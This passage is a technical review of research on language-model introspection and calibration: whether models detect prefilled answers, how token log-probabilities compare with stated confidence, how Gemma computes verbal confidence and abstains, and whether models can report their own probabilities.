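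The same method gave a different result for the entropy of Llama's upcoming prediction. Researchers can also read this entropy from Llama's states, but steering along its representation across a range of 0.93 changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 in chat and 0.06 on web text. The network therefore seems to make little use of this representation when setting its entropy.

### Does the model use the signal when asked about itself?

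Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama directly whether someone had prefilled its answer. In one case, they told it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled an answer that began "Haggis is". Across five such topics, Llama assigned the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

The researchers then replaced the internal states stored for the user's words with those from a prompt that asked specifically about haggis. The text stayed the same, but the opening now matched the topic implied by the stored states. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. For all eight topics tested, the reverse swap made the model call an opening it had chosen freely "prefilled" at some point in the answer. Swaps worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the network compares the answer with its stored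 plan only when it has to give a verdict.

Finally, they split the change the swap caused into two parts. The part in the directions that represent surprise and entropy did not alter the verdict, while the rest reproduced the swap's whole effect on it. So the comparison behind the verdict did not use the surprise representation, although that representation affected the model's predictions.

Llama may still be able to report its surprise. The swap changed the model's stored plan, so the test shows how the plan affects the verdict and could miss a separate contribution from surprise. The model's instructions were also to look for unnatural phrasing and changes of style, not improbable words. Finally, confidence ratings may draw on different signals from verdicts on prefilling.

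Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* had earlier found a similar reliance on stored plans in Claude Opus 4.1. When an experimenter prefilled the word "bread" where it made no sense, the model called it an accident. When the experimenter also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

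Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they ran some experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B, that all their models were well behind the frontier, and that their prompts were simple. They did not test agents, whose input mixes their own text with files and tool output. They also can't explain how the surprise representation changes the entropy.

Other work supports the idea that a model can contain a signal without basing its reports on it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report how active a chosen neuron was. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran, the reports often didn't change to match, so the models must have been inferring the value from other clues. For neurons in late layers at earlier positions, the reports were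 no better than chance. This is expected from the architecture, because few layers at later positions can read those values. Training on overwritten values fixed most of the problem.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to the text in question. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, contrasts this result with an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

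Llama, at least, seems to contain a rough version of the probability input and to use it when predicting the next token, but there is little evidence that models use it when someone asks about their own output. Supplying the probability directly would make it exact and available to every layer. A model might also be able to make better use of the signal it already has. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the internal states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its answers denied that anything had happened, although its intermediate states contained a clear detection signal that weakened in the final layers. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how such introspection could work raised the model's sensitivity to the insertions from 0.3% to 39.9%. If the surprise signal behaves the same way, better prompts or training could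 bring some of the benefit without any extra input.

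## How well do token probabilities track being right?

Giving a model its token probabilities can help it judge its answers only if improbable tokens are wrong more often than probable ones. Whether they are depends largely on how much of the answer a single token carries. The probability of the letter a model picks in a multiple-choice test is good evidence of whether it is right, because that letter is the whole answer. The evidence is weaker and harder to find in a page of reasoning, where no single token is the answer.

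### When one token is the whole answer

Kadavath and colleagues gave pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models gave each letter. For the largest models, these probabilities were close to how often each answer was correct on a wide range of tasks. This was true even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

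*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining would produce calibrated probabilities even though calibration is not its explicit objective. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability in all those cases would reduce the average surprise, which is what pretraining minimizes. A network can easily learn such a simple correction, so a well-trained model should have few of these errors left. Feedback training has a different objective and tends to concentrate probability on whatever gets the most reward.

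In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Yet the probability of the chosen letter still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, especially in the more accurate models. The average AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B (which got only 29% of the questions right), 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. All of these models are old by now, but the trend suggests that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better in stronger models.

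### What rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling is a simple method that often corrects this kind of overconfidence. It applies a temperature, as a sampler does, but uses it to correct the probabilities rather than to change how the model writes. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the right answers the lowest average negative log probability on a set of labeled questions. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed an RLHF-trained model's calibration on three different sets of questions.

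A suitable temperature can sometimes be found without labels. For each trained model, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, chose the single temperature that brought its probabilities closest to those of its base model, giving less weight to questions on which the two models preferred different options. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, this lowered the ECE of Gemma3-4B from 0.504 to 0.029. The average over 12 models was 0.051 after the correction.

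Like any remapping of confidence, temperature scaling can't make up for poor discrimination. With two options the ranking of answers never changes, so neither does AUROC. (With more options it can shift a little, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.)

Tuning the temperature can improve discrimination as well as calibration when it affects which answers the model samples. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and based the confidence on the groups. Tuning the temperature improved both measures because it changed the groups.

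Overconfidence in token probabilities is a weak objection to using them as an input. A network that receives its own logprobs during training can learn that a probability of 0.99 corresponds to 86% accuracy, and it has far more capacity than a one-number correction. Users may also need little beyond probabilities that separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labeled questions to set a cutoff, then let models decline to answer when the probability fell below it. This improved scores substantially when wrong answers were penalized.

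### When several wordings are right

Most questions aren't multiple choice. Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Hamlet*, and it gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.4, "William" 0.4 and "Christopher" (the start of "Christopher Marlowe") 0.2. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model gives "Canberra" 0.4, "Sydney" 0.4 and "Melbourne" 0.2.

| | *Hamlet* | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob of either leading token | −0.92 | −0.92 |
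| Entropy | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Total probability of the right answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The model is twice as likely to answer the *Hamlet* question correctly, yet its logprob and entropy are the same for both questions. To detect the difference, it would also need the rival tokens and would have to recognize that "William" and "Shakespeare" begin answers that name the same person.

Averaging token probabilities over the answer doesn't help, because the same answer can score higher when the model writes it out in full. If "William" and "Shakespeare" each have a probability of 0.4 as the first token, the surname alone scores 0.4. But "Shakespeare" is nearly certain after "William", so the geometric mean for the full name is about √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63. Kadavath and colleagues showed their models the answer options because they expected that, without them, probability would be split among variants such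 as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

One way around the problem is to sample many answers, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, by this measure, base models were well calibrated on open questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Chat models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Their theory predicts this, because it predicts calibration only when a model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. But calculating the share requires sampling many answers, and the probability input as proposed would not include it.

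Splitting probability among wordings seems to do less harm to short answers than the example suggests. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) looked only at the first token that carries content, skipping prefixes such as "Answer:". They computed the entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at that position and converted it to a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA.

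| Source of confidence | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the first content token | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten sampled answers | 11 | 0.793 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

The lead over agreement was statistically significant for only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so it is safer to treat the two methods as equal. The lead was also smaller on TriviaQA, where answers are longer and vary more in wording. Still, the result is close to direct evidence for the proposal, because the entropy at the first content token is one of the numbers the program would pass back. That token probably works so well because it determines which name the model gives, and the remaining tokens mostly complete the name.

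### Sure of the word, unsure of the fact

A high token probability can also mislead. *Certain but not Probable* tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek by asking them to flip a coin. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost exactly 1, and asking for a fair coin lowered it only to about 0.999. These probabilities reflected how strongly the models favored the word "heads", not the chance of a coin landing heads.

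A high token probability doesn't guarantee that a factual answer is right. If a model has picked up a misconception that is common in its training text, the wrong answer may be the most natural continuation and so have a high probability. Gabriel and Wang warn that their method is not expected to catch such confident falsehoods. Giving the model its own probabilities wouldn't catch them either. If it answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, with a probability of 0.99, the extra input would make the answer look certain. The input can flag an answer that could easily have come out differently, but it helps little with confident mistakes unless the model learns from training which topics tend to produce them.

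### Are the model's own words a better guide?

In 2023, models' stated confidence looked better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with conditional probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, all trained with RLHF. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for its conditional probabilities. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT did best when it had to give four guesses with a probability for each, which gave an ECE of 0.065, against 0.256 for its conditional probabilities. If models can already state a better number than their token probabilities provide, giving them those probabilities as input seems pointless.

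But Tian and colleagues estimated those probabilities by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed in meaning, because most vendors of such models didn't supply logprobs at the time. The advantage of stated confidence was also mainly in calibration. The researchers also measured the accuracy a system would reach if it answered only its most confident share of the questions, averaged over all shares. On this measure, ChatGPT's single stated guess scored 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.744 on SciQ, while its sampled probabilities scored 0.869 and 0.752. For Claude 1, the sampled probabilities were clearly ahead on TriviaQA, at 0.915 against 0.839. Stated confidence was clearly ahead for ChatGPT on TruthfulQA (0.545 against 0.418), where a popular misconception may well turn up in most of the ten samples.

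In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets and state a confidence for each answer. The geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.702. The token probabilities were too high in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but rescaling could largely correct this. These probabilities were calculated with the prompt that produced the answer. When Kim and Kang recalculated them for the same answers after the question alone, the AUROC fell to 0.568. The probability input would use the probabilities from the original prompt, because the program records each logprob as the model writes.

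In small open models, token probabilities separate right from wrong short answers better than the models' own statements do, by about 0.05 in one study and 0.12 in the other. A model could gain roughly that much by learning to use these probabilities. The difference may be smaller in the strongest current models, which neither study tested.

### When the answer follows a page of working

Token probabilities are harder to use for judging whether a long response is right, because one wrong step barely changes their geometric mean. In a 1,000-token response, if one token at the wrong step has a probability of 0.30 and the rest have 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.979, compared with 0.980 without the wrong step.

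The token probabilities of the final answer are no better a guide to whether it is right. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) had five open models write out solutions to mathematical word problems, and compared the probabilities of the final number with those of the whole response. The table gives the ECE for two of the models on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level problems, and GSMHard, a harder one.

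| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Final number | Whole response, arithmetic mean | Whole response, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |

For Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the final number is exactly 1 minus the accuracy on both datasets, so the model must have given that number a probability of almost 1 whether it was right or wrong. When it writes the final number, the model is mostly copying a result from its working, which is easy even when the result is wrong.

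Averaging over the whole response did better for every model and dataset. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because including the less certain tokens of the working lowers every score, which alone reduces an overconfident model's ECE. A plot of Llama's average token probability on GSM8K is more convincing. The average starts out similar for responses that end in right and wrong answers, then drifts up for the right ones and down for the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signal builds up from small differences over the response. They also note that the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to improbable tokens, often beat the arithmetic mean on GSMHard, so an occasional improbable step may point to an error.

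If information about correctness is spread across the reasoning steps, giving the model a logprob for every token has an advantage over any fixed average. The model could learn to attend to a doubtful step in the calculation and ignore an unusual choice of adjective. No study covered here tests whether it would.

The accuracy that a given probability implies also changes from task to task. When Ma and colleagues fitted a correction to Llama's final-number probabilities on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose by 0.189. Fitting the correction on GSM8K and applying it to GSMHard lowered the ECE by 0.209. A fixed correction can't adjust for a problem's difficulty, but a model that reads both the problem and the logprob might.

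The largest study of long answers is less encouraging. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, mostly to science questions. Training to follow instructions had pushed nearly all the probability onto a single answer letter in many models, so that confidence hardly varied from question to question. Models trained to reason at length differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early in their reasoning and showed the same collapse. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options as they went, and their final probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. (The saturated Qwen3 answers in the mathematics study were results of finished calculations, which may explain the difference.)

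Some of that collapse may be only apparent. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall in the same bin of a calibration plot, but their logprobs, about −0.01 and −0.0001, differ by a factor of 100. The chat models tested by Plaut and colleagues were also overconfident, yet they still tended to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. This is another reason not to give a model its probabilities in coarse bands.

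Müller and colleagues found that, for complete long responses, agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated, but stated confidence and a score that multiplies the confidence of individual tokens were not. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning breaks a similar kind of calibration. The two groups set their tasks differently, however. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. Either way, agreement between several attempts contains information that the logprobs of one attempt may lack.

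### Whose probabilities to feed back

If feedback training distorts a model's probabilities, it may be better to give the model the base model's probabilities as input. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these as a measure of confidence in *BaseCal*. The trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. This might be worthwhile because calibration can worsen over the later stages of training. For OLMo 2, an open model with published checkpoints, the ECE of its own probabilities on TriviaQA rose from 0.163 after training on example answers to 0.196 after training on preferences and 0.212 after training with automatic checks.

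The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: Brier | MMLU: ECE | MMLU: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| Trained model, temperature fitted on labeled answers | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Base model | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.147 |
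| Base model, estimated from the trained model's states | 0.039 | 0.185 | 0.034 | 0.150 |

The base model's probabilities are much better calibrated than the trained model's raw ones, but they aren't well calibrated everywhere. For Llama, their ECE on the three other datasets was between 0.19 and 0.30. A network that reads the probabilities can learn to correct their scale, so it is more useful to compare the base model's probabilities with the trained model's rescaled ones. On TriviaQA the two have nearly the same ECE and Brier score, which means they tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The same is true for OLMo 2. On MMLU the base model has a much lower Brier score at a similar ECE, so it seems to tell them apart better. Part of that gap may come from how the temperature was fitted, because another method of rescaling the trained model's probabilities reached 0.180.

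Tan and colleagues show that at any confidence cutoff from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers above the cutoff were more accurate with their method than with the trained model's own probabilities. This could happen without any improvement in ranking, because fewer answers clear the same cutoff when the score is less overconfident. They don't report AUROC, which would measure ranking directly.

The last row of the table may matter most for the proposal. To avoid running a second network, Tan and colleagues trained a linear map that estimates the base model's final internal state from the trained model's, then used the base model's output step to turn that estimate into probabilities. Fitting the map requires questions but not their correct answers. The map worked about as well on datasets it had not seen, whereas the ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on average. Feedback training apparently leaves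 most of the base model's calibration recoverable from the final state. Later positions can't read that state, so a program that passed the estimate back would give the network information it can't read directly.

On this evidence, the model's own logprobs remain a reasonable default, since rescaling them would correct most of their miscalibration. Adding the estimated base-model probability as another input would add little overhead, and the MMLU result gives some reason to expect it to help.

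## What does a model's stated confidence rest on now?

When someone asks a model how sure it is of the answer "Sydney", it could draw on the probability it gave that word, judge the finished answer afresh, or repeat the kind of figure that people attach to such answers. If stated confidence already followed the token probabilities closely, supplying them as an input would change little.

Researchers who study human decisions distinguish first-order from second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, confidence is read directly from the same evidence that produced the choice. For a language model, that evidence is the token distribution, so its confidence in "Sydney" would depend only on numbers such as the 0.40. In a second-order account, a separate evaluation produces the confidence and uses at least some other information. For example, a model might write "Sydney" and then,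 while processing the finished sentence, connect Australia's parliament with Canberra.

The two accounts differ most over errors. A purely first-order system can't detect a mistake it made with high confidence, because the same signal determines both its answer and its confidence. If it gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, it would report near certainty. A second-order evaluation can still rate that answer as probably wrong.

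### Where Gemma stores its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA. A new prompt then contained the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and an instruction to place the answer in one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had to name the class without any reasoning.

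The experiment relies on the order of the prompt. A transformer's state at one position can't depend on later text, and nothing up to the line break hints that Gemma will have to rate the answer. A confidence signal at the line break would therefore mean that Gemma evaluates its answers without being asked to. The alternative is that it works out a rating only at the end of the prompt, where it has to name a class.

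The researchers first tested steering. They took the 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated highest and the 25 correct answers it had rated lowest, and subtracted the low-rated group's average state from the high-rated group's. Adding a little of this difference to the state at the line break raised Gemma's later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the end of the prompt also worked, but its effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

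Next they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which hid the answer from Gemma, and its confidence ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original state at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the following token recovered none.

The line break might still hold a copy of the answer's content, from which later layers derive the confidence. To check this, the researchers copied the model's state at the line break from one question into its run on another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. These shifts were larger than those from swapping states between two answers of similar confidence. So the state at the line break carries some information about confidence that transfers between unrelated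 questions.

Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt with a 0-to-9 rating scale. In the table, "A to B" means position A could not attend to position B.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed, at most | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| End of prompt to question and answer | about 10% | – |
| End of prompt to token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |
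| End of prompt to line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Information from the answer's tokens apparently moves to the line break in the middle layers, and from there to the end of the prompt some layers later. The end of the prompt doesn't seem to get it directly from the question and answer. In the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal could pass through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them.

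Kumaran and colleagues call this stored signal the dominant source of stated confidence but not the only one. The blocking results give this mixed support. With the longer prompt, hiding the answer from every later position changed 70% of the ratings, and hiding it from every later position except the line break changed 40%. But hiding the line break from every later position changed only 20%. The steering and swapping results support the claim more strongly, and the main pattern held for two other datasets and for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, the signal grew during the reasoning and was strongest at its last token. Erasing the line break's state made no difference in this model, presumably because other positions held the same information.

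This route would suit the probability input. The program would attach each logprob to a token of the answer, and the model already gathers information from those positions at the line break. A trained network might therefore carry the logprobs to the rating along the same route.

### How much of that signal is token probability?

To test whether the stored signal merely summarizes the token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues computed six measures from each answer's logprobs: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together the six explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, and the minimum alone explained as much. Gemma's layer 40 state at the line break explained another 38%. In a separate analysis, the state alone explained about 75%.

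The researchers also intervened on the token just before the answer, whose final state determines the distribution for the answer's first token. Steering, restoring or erasing it didn't change the ratings. So Gemma's stated confidence doesn't seem to be read directly from the signal that produced the answer, which counts against a first-order account.

The 10% compares logprobs from the prompt in which Gemma answered with ratings from a later prompt. This mismatch doesn't seem to explain why the figure is low, because Gemma also gave a rating in the original prompt, and the mean logprob explained even less of the variance in that rating (4.9%, compared with 8.4% for the later one). The instability of the ratings is a better reason for caution. Ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.63, so either set explains only about 40% of the variance in the other, and 10% looks less small beside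 40% than beside 100%. The comparison with the 38% is also uneven, because the regression could use all of the thousands of entries in a state.

Kumaran and colleagues also report how well each signal predicts whether Gemma is right, which the percentages above don't measure. The AUROC is 0.75 for the mean logprob and 0.71 for stated confidence. The 0.71 comes from 7,858 questions. They don't state the sample behind the 0.75, but the linear probes plotted beside it (weighted sums of a state's entries, fitted to predict some property) used 3,000 questions. With that many questions, the sampling error would be about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The wording of the request matters about as much. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 gave 0.73, and the short prompt with the 0-to-9 scale gave 0.68.

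A gap of 0.04 makes the logprobs only slightly better than what Gemma already says. The stronger argument for supplying them is that the two signals overlap so little. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the average right and the average wrong answer on each signal, in standard deviations, and let $r$ be the correlation between the signals among answers that are all right or all wrong. If both signals are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups, the best weighted sum of them has the distance

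$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}}.$$

An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to $d_1 = 0.95$ and one of 0.71 to $d_2 = 0.78$. The mean logprob and stated confidence correlate at 0.29 overall, but part of that correlation arises because both signals track correctness, which implies an $r$ of about 0.20. Combining the two signals gives $d = 1.13$, or an AUROC of about 0.79. This is a rough estimate, because ratings in ten classes aren't normally distributed, but it suggests that Gemma could improve noticeably by taking its logprobs into account.

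The argument against giving a model its token probabilities starts from the finding that Gemma's internal state after the answer predicts its stated confidence far better than the logprobs do. If the extra information in that state is a better judgment of the answer, a couple of numbers per token would add little, and a developer would do better to train the model to report what its state already contains. Kumaran and colleagues lean toward interpreting the extra information this way, and describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They cite earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, whose classifiers distinguished true statements from false ones more accurately using internal states than using output probabilities.

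But a state can predict a model's stated confidence without reliably predicting whether its answer is correct. If the state at the line break reflected how familiar the topic was, it would predict stated confidence well even where familiarity was misleading. Stated confidence draws on this supposedly richer signal, yet it ranks Gemma's answers slightly worse than the mean logprob does. Information about correctness may also be lost between the state and the rating. A probe trained to predict correctness would help distinguish these explanations. Kumaran and colleagues trained such probes on the line break but show their accuracy only in a plot.

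### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), compares the two measures on the same questions. It tested four models on 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, each rewritten with four answer options. The models first had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled it with a fitted temperature, and asked for a stated confidence in a separate prompt. They then posed the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

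They fitted formulas that predicted abstention from the confidence recorded earlier. The table gives each formula's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the formula predicts no better than a constant guess and 1 if it predicts perfectly. All the formulas also included the question's difficulty, its subject and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. With these controls alone, the pseudo-R² was between 0.03 and 0.08.

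| Model | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Abstention predicted from token probability | From stated confidence | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Here the token probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does by 0.10 to 0.20, a much larger gap than on TriviaQA. The format probably widens the gap, because the whole answer is a single token, the option number. Adding either measure to the formula when it already contained the other also improved its predictions of when a model would abstain. A model's decision to abstain therefore reflects both measures, including the less accurate one. Gemma's stated confidence was barely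 better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted Gemma's abstentions better than the token probabilities did.

This looks like a poor way to decide which questions to answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If it had instead answered only the 43.4% of questions on which its token probability was highest, its accuracy would have been about 82%, with an AUROC of 0.75 and scores normally distributed as above. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so it may have abstained for reasons other than doubt about its own choice.

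Steering shows that such a signal causes abstention rather than just accompanying it. The researchers computed a direction for high confidence from Gemma's states just before it answered. Pushing those states toward low confidence raised its abstention rate from about 28% to 66.5%, and pushing them toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Abstaining more improved Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered only slightly, from 53.7% when steered toward high confidence to 59.2% when steered toward low confidence.

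The same states offer a partial test of whether the internal signal is richer. Linear probes on them explained up to 58% of the variance in the rescaled token probability and 39% of that in stated confidence. Adding either measure to the states to predict the other increased the explained variance by less than 0.3 percentage points. So the states contain nearly all the information the two measures share, and much more about each. But a probe trained to predict correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, no better than the token probability. In this test, Gemma's internal signal was richer about Gemma's behavior, but not about whether its answers were correct. A probe after the answer might do better, since Kumaran and colleagues found the strongest confidence signal there.

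The probability input would come too late to inform a model's decision to abstain, because the program has no logprob to pass back until the model has chosen an option. It could still help the model qualify or withdraw an answer it has already begun.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, reached a similar result without asking models to state their confidence. In the paper's game, a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate whose record it has seen. For models whose vendors supply token probabilities, Ackerman compared these decisions with the entropy over the answer options when the model had earlier answered the same question alone. Most models delegated more when the entropy had been high. After controlling for surface features such as the question's topic and length, the correlation between delegation and entropy reached nearly 0.5 in the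 best case. The correlation between delegation and whether the model's earlier answer had been right never exceeded 0.3. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models use an internal signal that correlates with their final probabilities.

### Can models report their own token probabilities?

A model may use a signal in its decisions and still be unable to report it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tests reports against token probabilities directly. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ in one grammatical feature, the experiment first measures which one a model finds more probable, and by how much:

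$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

It then asks the model which sentence is better English and computes a second difference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should match its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ better than it matches the $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ of another model B, even if B is almost identical to A. The 21 open models in the experiment included some that were almost identical, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

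In the grammar test, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. Replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the analysis accounted for this similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. A second test, which asked which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. Some of its texts were nonsense or random strings of words, so that models couldn't agree merely by knowing the correct answer.

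These experiments bear closely on the proposal because they concern the model's actual log-probabilities. But the models had to say which sentence or word was better, not which one they had found more probable, and a model that judges grammar well might rightly ignore its own probabilities. The models also judged text they hadn't written, and none had been trained to report probabilities. The results show that such reports don't arise without training, at least in open models from 2024, but leave open whether a model could learn to make them.

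Sampling temperature is a closely related case. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write a sentence about an elephant, a unicorn or a video game creature, then judge whether their temperature had been high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and answered "low" when asked for a factual one. In a second test, they judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

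Their failure isn't surprising, because the sampler applies the temperature outside the network, and the only trace it leaves is in which tokens are drawn. With the probability input, a model could compare the average surprise of its tokens with the entropy of its predictions. In the Australian example, the entropy is 0.85. The average surprise falls below that at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.06 at a temperature of 2. Such differences would be easy to detect over a few hundred tokens.

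That still wouldn't be privileged access, because an outsider with the same logprobs could make the same estimate. Song and colleagues limit the outsider's computation. Without that limit, an outsider could always copy the weights and examine every state. By their definition, a model has privileged access if it can report, with little computation, something that an outsider could learn only through a probe that takes a lot of computation.

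### Evidence about other inner states

Most other research on self-reports concerns a model's future behavior or artificial changes to its internal states, so it bears on token probabilities only indirectly. The best-known positive result is a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted features of its own answers, such as the second character, better than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behavior. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* argues that the second model may have done worse only because it was too different from the first to imitate it.

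Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without special training. Their tests included asking models to predict a given word of their own response and to forecast which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning. Models predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them (p = 0.021). The dilemma test is the closest to the question here because its target is a probability, averaged over ten reasoned answers. GPT-5.2's forecast, made without reasoning, was closer to that average than its immediate answer was. However, the target is the probability of a decision, which the model may reach through many different texts, not the logprob of any token. The study also compared each model with an average of its peers rather than with a very similar model, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

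In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. The results were more modest. Some GPT models changed their answer more often than after a neutral request to choose again, which suggests they could anticipate what they would have said.

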